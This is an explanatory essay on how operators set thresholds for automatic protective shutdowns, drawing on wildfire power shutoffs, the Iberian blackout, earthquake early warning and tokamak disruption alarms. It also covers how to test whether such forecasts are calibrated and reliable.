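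False alarms seem to do more damage when they lead someone to switch the system off. In August 1997 a Korean Air jet hit a hill on its approach to Guam, and 228 people died. The airport had a system that warned controllers when an aircraft flew too low, but a few officials at the US aviation regulator had decided to block nearly all its warnings there, for every flight, because so many were false. The National Transportation Safety Board listed this among the contributing causes.

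A breaker opens whether or not customers believe in it, so for automatic shutdowns the public's behaviour matters less than the danger that annoyed customers, managers or regulators will press for a less sensitive setting, or for none. Some people in the towns that PG&E's settings affect most are angry. One resident of Groveland, near Yosemite, told Type Investigations that the company was putting rural people at risk "for their safety more than our safety". But the same report quotes Baker as being very glad that somebody is worried about fires. So far the regulator has not required PG&E to reduce these outages, and the company has kept the settings but adjusted some that were too sensitive.

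### When protective trips spread: the Iberian blackout

On a power grid, one trip can cause another, so the costs of false trips can't simply be added up as if each were independent. Spain and Portugal lost their electricity at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, after a series of power plants disconnected to protect their own equipment. The two countries have nearly 60 million people, and the last supplies came back after about 17 hours, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026).

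The problem was high voltage. Some generators help keep voltage down by absorbing reactive power. When one disconnects, the voltage rises for the remaining plants, and if it rises far enough, their protection disconnects them too. Each shutdown may make sense for the plant itself while putting its neighbours in more danger.

According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, the grid lost 355 MW near Granada at 12:32:57. Nineteen seconds later another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz, followed within about two seconds by 928 MW across five provinces. By 12:33:19 the Spanish and Portuguese grids were falling out of step with the rest of Europe. Automatic schemes in both countries then cut off some customers to save the rest. The schemes worked as intended but could not stop the collapse. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*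 explains that engineers had designed them mainly for a shortage of generation.

Some plants disconnected too early. The panel found that many protection settings departed from the rules or did not suit the grid's needs. Some plants had a lower voltage threshold than the rules allowed, and some tripped instantly, without the short delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Many rooftop solar systems also tripped on high voltage. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) notes that such small systems can trip even when the voltage on the transmission grid is acceptable.

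It is harder to say which of the large trips were premature, but Granada is the clearest candidate. According to Modern Power Systems, the 400 kV grid there was at 417.9 kV, below both the usual European limit of 420 kV and Spain's limit of 435 kV. In *The SO presents its report* (2025), the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, called the disconnection that set off the incident incorrect. It had an interest in saying so, because the main alternative was to blame its own voltage management. But *Spanish government identifies critical failures in the 28-A blackout* (Giorgi, 2025) reports that Spain's energy minister also said some generators had disconnected before the voltage passed the legal thresholds.

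The relay at Granada may still have measured a real overvoltage. It was on the 220 kV side of a transformer that several plants shared, and according to EPRI, an American electricity research institute, fast voltage changes on the 400 kV side caused overvoltage there. For the first Badajoz trip, instruments showed 435.4 kV on the 400 kV grid, but the loss of the plants may already have affected that reading. When the panel published its factual report in October 2025, it did not know why the Badajoz plants, or most of those that followed, had tripped.

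Early trips were also only one of several causes. The panel's simulations showed that a larger reserve of voltage control could have prevented the cascade. Some conventional plants had absorbed less reactive power than the operator expected, and staff had to switch other equipment by hand, which took too long. With more reserve, the same false trips would probably have had little effect. The harm from a false trip therefore depends partly on the state of the system, little of which the owner of a single plant can see.

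Engineers design grids to survive the loss of any one large component, and 355 MW was a modest loss for Spain. The danger came from many plants responding to the same condition within seconds. If a hundred plants used the same forecasting model to trigger shutdowns, one error in it could likewise stop them all at once, and a test at a single plant would not reveal the problem.

Restoring the whole grid was harder than restoring its parts one at a time would have been. Operators in several Spanish regions tried to restart from local power stations and failed, so they had to wait for electricity from neighbouring areas. Telephone systems at generators and local network companies, which depended on the grid, had also stopped working, and this slowed the restoration.

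### Who bears the cost

Type Investigations found that rural communities in California had seven times as many fast-trip outages as urban and suburban areas. Rural outages also tended to last longer. The newsroom estimates that more than 20,000 customers who need electricity for medical reasons live on circuits with at least ten outages a year, all of them in rural areas.

This pattern partly follows the risk of fire, because rural lines run through forests and the people who live near them have the most to lose if a fire starts. But PG&E and its other customers also benefit by not having to pay for fire damage, while those who lose power bear most of the cost of prevention. The owner of a Groveland saloon put his losses over the July Fourth weekend of 2023 at $60,000 or more. Customers can ask PG&E to reimburse only losses caused by its negligence.

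PG&E also has fewer duties during a fast-trip outage than during a planned shutoff. For planned shutoffs, California requires a plan that covers support for vulnerable customers and centres where people can charge their devices. It has no such requirement for fast-trip outages, and PG&E argues that it can hardly open centres for outages it doesn't see coming. Between 2022 and July 2025, PG&E had 12 planned shutoffs and more than 8,600 fast-trip outages.

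Nobody knows how many of the 8,600 were false trips. PG&E listed the cause as "unknown" for about 40% of fast-trip outages from 2022 to 2024, though some of those may still have prevented a fire. The outages that the company caused itself, through software glitches or maintenance accidents, are clearer failures. Their share rose from 4% in 2022 to 13% in 2024.

Shutoffs can also burden urban areas. Xcel's December shutoffs in Colorado affected the Denver and Boulder areas, where many people remembered the 2021 Marshall Fire. A similar windstorm had driven that fire, which destroyed 1,084 homes.

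### Counting the missed trips

Failing to shut down once can cost more than years of needless shutdowns. The 2018 Camp Fire, which investigators linked to a damaged PG&E transmission tower, killed 85 people and destroyed nearly 19,000 structures. In its 2020 bankruptcy plan, the company set aside $13.5 billion for victims of this and earlier fires, and billions more for insurers and local governments.

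In October 2019, PG&E cut power to about 1.8 million customers over several shutoffs. If each of them lost one kilowatt for two days, the total would be 86,400 MWh, worth about $0.9 billion at MISO's value and $3.1 billion at the Texas one. On these rough figures, it would take four or five such months to match the payment to victims at the Texas value, or about fifteen at MISO's. The comparison doesn't properly account for deaths on either side. A missed trip costs much more than a false one, but the number of false trips still matters.

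The average cost of rare disasters is also hard to estimate from a short record. If a missed trip costs as much as 1,000 false trips and happens once a century on average, it costs the equivalent of ten false trips a year. But a utility with only 20 years of records has about an 82% chance of having seen no such disaster. Its accounts would then show only the false trips, and managers would have good reason to think the protection was too sensitive. If one disaster did fall within those 20 years, a simple average would put the cost at 50 false trips a year, five times too high.

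California's policy has followed much this pattern. The state first allowed planned shutoffs years before the Camp Fire, but PG&E used them regularly only from 2019. It introduced fast-trip settings in 2021, soon after a tree on one of its lines started the Dixie Fire. Some of this change was sensible, since the fires exposed real faults in the company's equipment and climate change is making fire weather worse. But a utility that judges the danger from its own recent history will tend to do too little before a disaster and too much after it. Records from many companies give a steadier estimate, because a hundred utilities with the risk in this example would together have about one such disaster a year on average.

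## How likely the harm must be before a shutdown is justified

An operator who knows roughly what a shutdown costs, and what a missed one would lose, can work out how probable the harm must be before stopping makes sense. Call the cost of the shutdown C and the loss it would prevent L. Shutting down costs C whether or not the harm was coming. Carrying on costs L if the harm comes and nothing if it doesn't, so at a probability p it costs pL on average. Shutting down is therefore cheaper when

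C < pL, or p > C/L

The action threshold is C/L, the cost of a shutdown divided by the loss it would prevent. If a shutdown costs $2 million and would prevent a $500 million fire, the threshold is 0.4%, or one chance in 250. An operator who shut down every time the probability was exactly 0.4% would average 249 needless shutdowns for each one that prevented a fire, and would break even.

Weather forecasters call this the cost-loss model. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces it to Ångström in 1922, while *GenCast* (2023), which describes a machine-learning weather model, credits Thompson (1952). *MW-Nowcast* (2026) still uses it to test whether forecasts of extreme rain make protective decisions cheaper. Richardson also collects cost-loss ratios from studies of real decisions, all low enough that users should act on harms that probably won't happen: 0.03 for drying raisins,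 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads.

Users of the same forecast may need very different thresholds. Richardson examined a yes-or-no forecast of rain five days ahead. Users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 got up to 40% of the benefit of a perfect forecast, but those with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 got none. A forecaster who announces only "danger" or "no danger" in effect chooses one threshold for everyone, and that threshold is unlikely to suit a utility whose ratio is 0.004.

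Ranking power lines by risk identifies the most dangerous ones, but it doesn't show whether the danger outweighs the harm of a shutdown. *Quantifying Metrics for Wildfire Ignition Risk from Geographic Data* (2024) tested a rule that shut off every power line whose risk was above the 95th percentile for all lines and scenarios. The rule shut off 10 to 100 times more lines than utilities have in the past.

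The probability and the loss must also describe the same event. A PG&E circuit in a high fire-threat district averages one ignition every three years, or a chance of roughly 0.09% a day. But according to Warner and colleagues, only 4.5% of the ignitions on the company's lines from 2015 to 2023 grew beyond 10 acres. If p is the chance of any ignition, L must be the average loss over all ignitions, most of which do little damage. An analyst who combined the chance of any ignition with the loss from a fire that destroys a town would order far too many shutdowns.

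### When other protection remains

The simple rule assumes that no other safeguard would prevent the loss, but a power line also has a relay and a breaker. If the operator ignores the forecast and a branch hits the wire, a measured-fault trip may still prevent the fire. The benefit of the forecast trip is therefore limited to preventing losses that the fault trip would not have prevented.

Suppose the fault trip averts a share b of the loss. Carrying on then costs p(1 − b)L on average, and the threshold becomes

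p > C / ((1 − b)L)

With the same $2 million shutdown cost and $500 million loss, a fault trip that averts 80% of the loss leaves $100 million for a forecast-triggered shutdown to prevent. This raises the threshold from 0.4% to 2%. At a forecast probability of 1%, cutting the power is therefore justified under the simple rule but not under the extended rule.

| Share of the loss that the fault trip averts | Threshold for a forecast trip |
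|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 2% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 40% |

The threshold rises steeply as b approaches 1, so small errors in b matter a great deal when the fault protection is good. The best available figure for power lines is the 82% cut in ignitions that Warner and colleagues estimated for fast-trip settings. Their confidence interval of 67% to 90% would put the threshold in this example between 1.2% and 4%.

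Even that range is too narrow, because the estimate is based on ignitions rather than the losses used in the formula. If the fires that fast-trip settings fail to prevent tend to start in the strongest winds, they will be worse than average, and the settings will avert less than 82% of the loss. Warner and colleagues suggest that utilities may want to use planned shutoffs as well, since the settings don't stop every fire.

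An operator can also easily count the benefit of the fault trip twice. In this formula, p is the chance of harm with the fault protection switched off. Warner and colleagues trained their model of baseline risk on ignitions from 2015 to 2019, before PG&E adopted its main fire-prevention measures. A model trained on later years would give lower probabilities, because the fast-trip settings already protected the lines in its data. An operator who then also raised the threshold to account for the fault trip would leave the power on too often.

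### Imperfect shutdowns and unplanned outages

The forecast trip may also fail to prevent some of the loss. A utility can leave a dangerous line energised because a hospital depends on it, or start a fire when it restores power to a damaged line. If the shutdown averts a share e of the loss, including any part the fault trip still averts, the threshold is C / ((e − b)L). With b at 80%, the threshold is about 2.7% if e is 95% and 8% if e is 85%. If e is no larger than b, no forecast can justify the shutdown.

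A power cut has its full cost even if it removes little of the danger, whereas a warning's cost and benefit both shrink when people ignore it. Those people neither pay for protection nor gain from it. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith give a formula for the expected cost when only a share of the audience complies. As long as that share doesn't change, the probability threshold for a warning stays at C/L, the cost of protection divided by the loss it would prevent.

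Fault trips also interrupt the service, which pushes the threshold down again. Let f be the chance that a fault trip will cut the power during the dangerous period, whether or not the fault would have caused a fire, and let D be the cost of that outage. The rule becomes

p > (C − fD) / ((1 − b)L)

If f is 40% and D is $1.5 million, keeping the power on already costs $600,000 in expected outages, so the threshold falls from 2% to 1.4%. In a severe storm, fD may be as large as C, and a planned shutdown then costs nothing extra on average. The Colorado windstorm of December 2025, where the weather caused most of the outages, may have come close to this in places. But D is often smaller than C for the same line, because a planned shutdown starts before the wind arrives and ends only after the wind has passed and crews have checked the line.

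### Deciding now or waiting for the next forecast

Before a windstorm, the operator gets several forecasts and several chances to act, rather than the one of each assumed so far. Tomorrow's forecast will probably be better than today's, but waiting for it leaves less time to warn customers, deliver batteries and bring in crews.

Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, extend the cost-loss model to two forecasts. Their example is an outdoor event on Saturday that the organiser can cancel cheaply on Thursday or at a higher price on Friday. Write C₂ for the cost of acting at the first forecast and C₁ for the cost of acting at the second. Acting now is right if

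C₂ < p′C₁ + (1 − p′)p̂L

Here p′ is the chance that the second forecast will be bad enough to make the organiser act, and p̂ is the chance of harm if it isn't that bad. Both depend on a forecast that doesn't exist yet, so to estimate them the organiser has to know how much forecasts usually change from one day to the next.

Consider a utility two days before a windstorm. Fault protection has reduced the loss at stake to $100 million, and ordering a shutdown today costs $2 million. The forecast probability of the harm is 3%, which is above the 2% threshold, so the basic rule says to order the shutdown. But the utility knows from experience that there is a 25% chance that tomorrow's forecast will be 9% and a 75% chance that it will be 1%. A shutdown ordered tomorrow would cost $3 million because customers would get less notice, so tomorrow's threshold is 3%. The utility would shut down at 9%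 and carry on at 1%. Waiting therefore costs, on average,

25% × $3 million + 75% × 1% × $100 million = $1.5 million

This is less than the $2 million for acting today. The utility should wait, even though the forecast is above today's threshold, because there is a good chance that it won't need the shutdown at all.

Whether the utility should wait for a new forecast depends on how fast the cost of a shutdown rises. Waiting and shutting down now are equally costly if the late shutdown costs $5 million. If it cost $6 million, waiting would cost $2.25 million and the utility should order the shutdown now. Waiting is also pointless if the new forecast can't change the decision. If tomorrow's forecast were certain to be 3% again, waiting would cost $3 million.

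The utility can often do better than either choice by preparing for a shutdown without committing to one. Suppose that notifying customers today costs $200,000 and keeps the cost of a shutdown tomorrow at $2 million, even where a shutdown without notice would cost $6 million. The average cost is then $1.45 million. Utilities do something like this when they warn customers and later call off the shutoff. *Data-Driven Analysis of Wildfire Post-Event Reports*, by Khan, Mohsenian-Rad and Parvania, found that 11.4% of the records in the reports it analysed were shutoffs of this kind. Such a cancellation may mean that the utility used its time well, though it can look like indecision.

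With more than two forecasts, the operator faces what mathematicians call a stopping problem. The usual method is to start at the last moment when a shutdown is still possible, find the best choice for each forecast that might arrive, and then work backwards one step at a time. At each step, the operator compares the loss from acting at once with the average loss from waiting and choosing well later. Jewson and colleagues tried their two-step version on real temperature forecasts. Overall, it made better decisions than three simpler rules, although the best of these beat it at some settings.

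A limit on the number of shutdowns also affects how likely the harm must be to justify one. *Optimally Scheduling Public Safety Power Shutoffs* (Lesage-Landry, Pellerin and colleagues, 2022) models a utility that is penalized for each shutoff beyond a planned number. Each early shutoff leaves one fewer without penalty for a worse storm that may come later in the season. The same forecast might therefore justify a shutoff in the last week of the season but not in the first.

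Waiting makes sense on a scale of seconds too, though much less often. *Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) defines the cost of delay as the difference in expected value between taking the best action now and taking the best action later. Wu, Beck and Heaton (2012), in *Decision criteria for Earthquake Early Warning applications*, point out that it may be better for an automatic system to wait for the next update of an earthquake's size and location if it would still have time to finish the protective action. This can be reasonable for a lift that needs a few seconds to reach the nearest floor, but not for a high-speed train, which needs all the available time to brake.

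### How many false earthquake alerts to accept

The most thorough study of an alert threshold for automatic action concerns earthquakes. In *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) imagined a perfect warning system that has an earthquake's final size and extent the moment it starts. Even with this system, the real shaking at a particular building would be between half and twice the predicted value only about two thirds of the time.

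Researchers simulated millions of earthquakes in California and compared the predicted shaking with the shaking that a user would feel. For a user who suffers damage when the ground accelerates at more than 20% of gravity, acting when the predicted shaking exceeded that level caught only 28% of the damaging earthquakes. Under this strategy, the user acts when the probability of damage is at least 50%.

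This result is poor because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones. Most damaging shaking therefore comes from earthquakes that the system predicted would be harmless at the site. To catch these cases, the user has to act on predictions of shaking well below the damaging level, and most such alerts will be false.

Whether this pays depends on how the damage compares with the cost of acting. Minson and colleagues call this ratio r, which is the cost-loss ratio turned upside down. Their formula for the share of the avoidable cost that the system saves can be written as

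saving = share of damaging earthquakes caught × (1 − 1 / (r × share of alerts that are correct))

The first three columns of the table give their results for damage at 20% of gravity, and the last three apply the formula to users with different ratios.

| Act when the probability of damage exceeds | Damaging earthquakes caught | False alerts | Saving if r = 100 | Saving if r = 5 | Saving if r = 2 |
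|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 6% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| 50% | 28% | 31% | 28% | 20% | 8% |
| 10% | 73% | 70% | 71% | 24% | −49% |

A user with r = 100 who acts at a probability of 5% saves 80%, although 79% of the alerts are false. The cost-loss rule would set this user's threshold even lower, at 1%. A user with r = 2 who acted at 10% would lose more from false alerts than the system saved.

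People who can take cover under a desk should accept many false alarms, since doing so takes a few seconds and may save them from a falling bookcase. Similar reasoning applies to lifts that open their doors at the nearest floor, and to trains where slowing down causes only a short delay. According to PreventionWeb's *California earthquake early-warning system will mean false alarms*, a user with an excellent chance of being warned of two damaging earthquakes in a decade should expect about four false warnings in the same period. Minson considered this a minor drawback and gave the example of slowing a train to prevent a derailment.

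The threshold for acting on a warning is high for nuclear power plants because an emergency shutdown costs more than $250 million and shortens the reactor's life. For these reasons, Minson and colleagues doubt that earthquake warnings suit such plants. Reactors also have protection that responds to measured conditions, which raises the threshold further.

Low thresholds also allow earlier warnings, because weak shaking is easier to predict early. *The limits of earthquake early warning* (Minson, Meier and colleagues, 2018) found that users who accept alerts for weaker shaking get longer warnings on average. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* simulated the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye and found that thresholds set at weak or light shaking would have given up to 20 to 30 seconds of warning to some places that later shook strongly or severely.

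In the same simulation, the real system's software made errors that a perfect system would not. It at first put one of the earthquakes in the wrong place, and it tended to underestimate the largest ones. People's responses are also uncertain, and *How low should we go when warning for earthquakes?* (2019) cautions that much of what is known about responses to alerts comes from anecdotes. The case for a low threshold is therefore stronger for automatic equipment than for public warnings.

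### Poorly known probabilities and very large losses

Critics of such calculations can object that nobody knows a probability of 0.4% well enough to act on it. If the true chance of a fire on a certain kind of day is 2%, there is a 13% chance that 100 such days will pass without one. An operator with that record could easily believe that the chance was below 0.4%. Even good calibration tests need many cases, and there are few to test against when disasters are rare.

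This is a serious practical problem, but leaving the power on doesn't avoid it, because an operator who does so is acting as though the probability were below the threshold. Doubt about the forecast can also favour a shutdown. Suppose an operator sees a 90% chance that the true probability is 0.2% and a 10% chance that it is 5%. The average is 0.68%, which is above the simple threshold of 0.4%, even though the operator's best single guess is below it.

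Seismologists face this difficulty in an extreme form, because the daily chance of a severe earthquake often stays below 1% even during a seismic crisis. *Quantitative Protocols for Decision-Making in Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Woo, 2017) proposes rules that allow for uncertainty in both the probability and the ratio of the loss avoided to the cost of acting. A utility could do the same by calculating its shutdown threshold for a range of values. If the forecast is far above or far below all the resulting thresholds, the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. If it falls among them, a single threshold would imply too much precision, and the operator would do better to look for a cheaper or more reversible step.

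The loss is often as poorly known as the probability, because a short record may contain none of the rare disasters that account for most of the average loss. If one ignition in 1,000 caused a $10 billion disaster, such fires would add $10 million to the average loss per ignition. A utility with no such fire in its records would set its shutdown threshold too high.

The basic rule also assumes that a loss of $500 million is 250 times as bad as a loss of $2 million. Richardson lists this as a limitation of the model, along with the assumption that all consequences can be expressed as numbers. If a single fire could bankrupt a company, it has reason to shut down at a lower probability of harm. PG&E, for example, filed for bankruptcy in 2019 with about $30 billion in wildfire liabilities. But bankruptcy also limits what the owners can lose, and the rest of the damage falls on the victims. A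 threshold based only on the company's own losses could therefore be too high for the public.

Some engineers plan for the worst case. *Large-Scale Resilience Planning for Wildfire-Prone Electricity-System via Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2026) describes a method for deciding where to divide circuits into sections and where to use fast-trip settings, so that the worst-case risk of ignition is as low as possible. This protects better against an unlucky season than planning for an average one. Planners must still judge probability, because they have to decide which bad cases are plausible. In *Sectionalization and Fast-Trip Planning for Ignition Risk Mitigation*, an online guide to such a framework, the planner chooses how often the real number of ignitions may fall outside the range the plan covers.

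### When one group pays to protect another

C and L are totals, so they don't show who bears the harm. A shutoff in the hills may protect a town that never loses power. *Reinforcement Learning for Public Safety Power Shutoffs Under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2026) notes that shutoffs have fallen unequally on medically vulnerable people and low-income households. If an analyst measures the cost of a shutoff by what customers would pay to keep their electricity, poorer households also count for less, because they can afford to pay less.

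One remedy is to give some people's losses more weight. Warner and colleagues use a separate value of lost electricity for customers with medical devices, and *Optimal SVI-Weighted PSPS Decisions with Decision-Dependent Outage Uncertainty* (2025) weights shutoff decisions by social vulnerability. If half of the $2 million cost falls on people whose losses count three times as much, the weighted cost is $4 million and the threshold doubles from 2% to 4%. But the same people may also be least able to escape a fire, so their fire losses should be weighted too. If half of the fire loss also counted three times as much, the threshold would return to 2%.

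Weights also don't help the people whose power still goes off. A utility that pays for batteries large enough to run an oxygen machine reduces the harm to them, which lowers both C and the probability at which a shutdown is justified. Compensation also makes the utility bear the cost of its decisions. If a $2 million shutdown costs the company only $200,000 because customers bear the rest, the company's own threshold is 0.2%, while the threshold that counts everyone's costs is 2%. The company would shut down far too often, even though the calculation would look sound in its own accounts.

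Even if the harms of shutting off the power and of leaving it on are added up fairly, some people would object that a company shouldn't deliberately endanger one person to protect others. This objection has some force for a patient who depends on electricity, because the company can identify that patient in advance. But it is weaker than it would be if the company were a bystander, because the company's own line would start the fire. The company is responsible for the danger on both sides, and leaving the power on is also its choice.

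### The precautionary objection

Precautionary rules reject the calculation more completely. In their strong form, they require action against a possible catastrophe however unlikely it is. Their appeal is easy to see after a disaster, when a 2% threshold seems like permission to take a 1-in-50 chance of a town burning down.

Applied consistently, though, the strong rule would keep the power off through every dry season, since the chance of a fire is never zero. The rule also can't settle cases where both choices could kill people. A long blackout can be deadly, as it was in New York in 2003, so a precautionary rule about blackouts would forbid the same shutdown that a precautionary rule about fires requires. Whoever decides has to compare how likely and how severe the two dangers are.

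Weaker versions of the precautionary principle are easier to defend. The Rio Declaration of 1992 holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Because the measures must be cost-effective, this version leaves room for a threshold and mainly rules out waiting for proof. It also emphasises whether a mistake can be undone, which the cost-loss ratio (C/L) omits unless the analyst adds it. A train stopped by a false alarm can restart within minutes, whereas a derailment is irreversible. Where the shutdown itself may do permanent harm, as a power cut can to someone on an oxygen machine, precaution no longer clearly favours stopping.

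## How to test whether the forecast is good enough

An action threshold helps only if the forecast probabilities are roughly right. When the harm is rare, a model can be right in almost every check and still trigger far too many shutdowns.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a model checks a power line once a minute and wrongly predicts a failure in one check out of 10,000. Over the 525,600 minutes in a year, it raises about 53 false alarms. If a real failure occurs once in ten years and the model predicts it 95% of the time, there are roughly 550 false alarms for each true one. The operator in the earlier example, with a $2 million shutdown and a $500 million loss, broke even at 249 needless shutdowns for each useful one, so this model would cost that operator more than it saved.

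Accuracy is a poor measure of the forecast. The model is correct in 99.99% of its checks, but a program that never raised an alarm would be more accurate, because it would be wrong in only about one check in five million.

The calculation counts every false check as a separate alarm, which is correct only if the errors are independent. Checks a minute apart usually use overlapping data. If each one uses the last hour of data, two neighbouring checks share 59 of their 60 minutes, so whatever caused one error will probably cause the next. The average stays at 53 false checks a year, but they come in runs. If a run lasts ten checks on average, there are about five false alarms a year, or 55 for each true one.

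Overlap also makes it less effective to wait for two alarms in a row before shutting down. If errors were independent, two false checks in a row would occur about once in 190 years. If half of all false checks are immediately followed by another, about 13 false alarms a year remain, and the operator loses a minute of lead time.

Missed trips are even harder to measure. To show with 95% confidence that a model catches at least 95% of harms, a tester needs to see it catch 59 in a row. A single line with one harm per decade would take 590 years to produce that many. Testers therefore combine records from many sites, simulate the harm, or study machines that fail often.

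### A test on 9,022 simulated faults

*Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026) compared three machine-learning detectors on 9,022 simulated faults on a 90 kV line, each recorded for one second at eight relay locations. The detectors were a collection of decision trees, a small neural network, and logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements. Every 2.5 milliseconds, each detector classified the last 20 milliseconds of data (a "window") as containing a fault or not.

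Researchers usually rate such detectors by the AUC, the area under a curve that plots faults caught against false alarms. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random fault window higher than a random healthy one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. All three detectors had an AUC above 0.999.

A relay also needs a threshold, which the AUC leaves out. Oelhaf and colleagues set each detector's threshold to miss as few faults as possible while tripping falsely in no more than 0.1% of healthy windows. The table shows the results on recordings not used in training. The last row is a simple rule based on unbalanced current, included as a reference and much cruder than a complete relay.

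| Detector | AUC | Fault windows missed | Missed in the first window of a fault | False trips per window after the fault | Recordings with such a false trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 0.99999 | 0.007% | 2.1% | 0.14% | 11.3% |
| Neural network | 0.9997 | 0.008% | 10.8% | 0.12% | 12.7% |
| Logistic regression | 0.9993 | 1.99% | 29.3% | 0.16% | 16.8% |
| Current rule | 0.970 | 38.3% | 99.97% | 0.16% | 19.1% |

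Logistic regression missed about 280 times as many fault windows as the decision trees, although their AUCs differed by only 0.0007. A buyer who saw only the AUCs would have thought the two models equally good.

The false trips came mostly just after the fault had ended, probably because of leftover disturbances on the line. The rate was only 0.12% to 0.16% per window, but each recording has roughly 160 such windows, judging by the study's totals. The trees' errors therefore affected 11.3% of recordings, or about one in nine. The share would have been about 20% if the errors had been independent, but they came in clusters.

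Cutting the allowed rate of false trips to a tenth reduced the share of affected recordings to about 2%. It also raised the share of windows with missed faults to 0.2% for the trees, 0.04% for the network and 16% for logistic regression. At a hundredth of the original rate, the trees missed 1.6% and the network 3.1%, so the best detector depends on how many false trips the operator will accept. When the thresholds were applied to new recordings, false trips exceeded the limit in 17 of 60 test runs, by a factor of up to 1.9.

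Oelhaf and colleagues used only simulated faults and perfectly synchronised measurements. Their recordings contained no harmless events such as switching operations or transformers starting up, which can look like faults. They say their results don't show that the detectors are ready for use.

### Why forecasting is harder

This study tested fault detection, not forecasting. Detection uses data that already contain the fault, while forecasting can use only the conditions before any fault occurs.

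PG&E's outage model estimates the chance of an outage for each hour in each 0.7 km square of the company's territory, using weather, trees, terrain and the age of equipment. In a 2026 presentation, PG&E reported an average AUC of 0.72 across the causes of outages, and 0.84 for outages caused by vegetation. Both figures are far below 0.999, although the two tasks are too different for a strict comparison.

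A forecast with an AUC of 0.72 can still be useful. Whether a branch breaks in a particular hour is largely chance, and a model that correctly puts the risk at 0.5% today and 0.01% tomorrow is valuable even if nothing happens on most 0.5% days. But the AUC doesn't measure whether 0.5% is correct. It depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged but move many days below the action threshold.

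Fusion experiments come closer to having a well-tested forecast trip. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that holds very hot plasma in a magnetic field. Sometimes the plasma suddenly escapes, which is called a disruption, and can damage the machine. Researchers use models to try to predict disruptions some milliseconds ahead, so that a valve can inject gas and limit the damage. Disruptions are common. In the databases from three tokamaks used in *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms* (Koshizuka and Yaguchi, 2026), 14.5% to 31.4% of the plasma discharges ended in one. Researchers can therefore test forecasts on thousands of failures, which no power company could do with catastrophic fires.

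### Back-testing on later years

In a back-test, the tester runs the finished model on past data that was not used to build it, and counts the alarms and the harms. This data should come from a later period than the training data.

A forecast can raise more false alarms in live use than in tests on randomly shuffled data. *A real-time disruption prediction and mitigation system for the EXL-50U spherical torus* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a Chinese tokamak. The team randomly divided 802 discharges into five groups and tested the model on each group after training it on the other four. The model raised false alarms in 7.2% of the harmless discharges. When it ran live on 160 later discharges, it raised false alarms in 18 of 109 harmless ones, or 16.5%. It caught 42 of 51 disruptions at least 15 milliseconds ahead, almost the same share as in the first test.

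Zhou and colleagues explain that shuffling mixes discharges from different operating periods, which makes the test cases more like the training cases. The same would happen if a utility shuffled hourly weather data, because neighbouring hours of one storm would end up in both the training and test sets. A fair test holds out whole years and keeps all the hours of a storm in the same set.

The test should also use the alarms that the model would actually have raised. Koshizuka and Yaguchi trained the same model three times, changing only the random numbers used in training. On one tokamak, the three versions ranked dangerous discharges about equally well, with scores from 0.77 to 0.87. The researchers then fixed a threshold for each version and required each alarm to come at least 40 milliseconds before the disruption. The resulting F1 scores were 0.098, 0.441 and 0.613. F1 combines the share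 of disruptions caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and its maximum is 1. The scores differed partly because the team had fewer than 1,200 discharges for setting each threshold. A supplier could make an unreliable method look good by training several versions and reporting the best one.

Testers also need to define a false alarm before they start counting. *Towards Transparent and Accurate Plasma State Monitoring at JET* (2025) reports that many supposedly false alarms at JET, a large tokamak in England, fell within 200 milliseconds of real instabilities in the plasma. Counting these as correct lowered the false-alarm rate and raised the success rate considerably. That may well be fair, but a supplier could make the same argument after a test to excuse a bad result.

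For weather, a back-test has to use the forecasts that were available at the time. In *Benefits of using machine learning and probabilistic forecasting*, written for Southern California Edison, Siuta (2024) says that high-resolution weather models have systematic errors in complex terrain, partly because a grid of about 1 km can't represent the terrain properly. A test that used measured wind would leave those errors out. PG&E calibrates its shutoff guidance with an hourly record of simulated weather from 1995 to 2025. Such a record can show how often a rule would have cut the power over that period, but not how often a wrong forecast would have done so.

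Even a careful back-test covers only the harms that happened and the equipment of the time.

### Calibration at low probabilities

A model is well calibrated if events to which it gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Calibration matters most near the probability that triggers a shutdown, which may be below 1% for a rare disaster.

Few events happen at such low probabilities, so the check needs a lot of data. If a model gives a 0.4% chance on each of 1,000 days, about four events should follow. By chance, the count could easily range from one to eight, and true rates of 0.2% or 0.8% would often give counts in the same range. Over 10,000 such days, the expected count is 40, and a true rate of 0.8% would be clearly distinguishable because it would give about 80. A utility can collect data faster by counting many lines at once, but a hundred lines in one storm provide much less evidence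 than a hundred lines in separate storms.

*Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) explains that forecasts can pass the usual overall calibration test and still be unreliable for extreme events. Quiet days are so common that they dominate any average. In *EVEREST* (2026), a study of solar-flare forecasts, one calibration check used 71,625 periods without a large flare and only 104 with one. An approver who sees a good calibration score should therefore ask how many real events it includes.

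Calibration alone isn't enough either. A model that forecast the long-run average risk every day would be perfectly calibrated, but an operator could never use it to decide which day to shut down.

### Unusual conditions

The worst fires and storms tend to come in conditions with few precedents, so a machine-learning model has few similar cases to learn from. Recent evidence on weather is more encouraging than critics expected, as they have long suspected that such models fail on record-breaking events.

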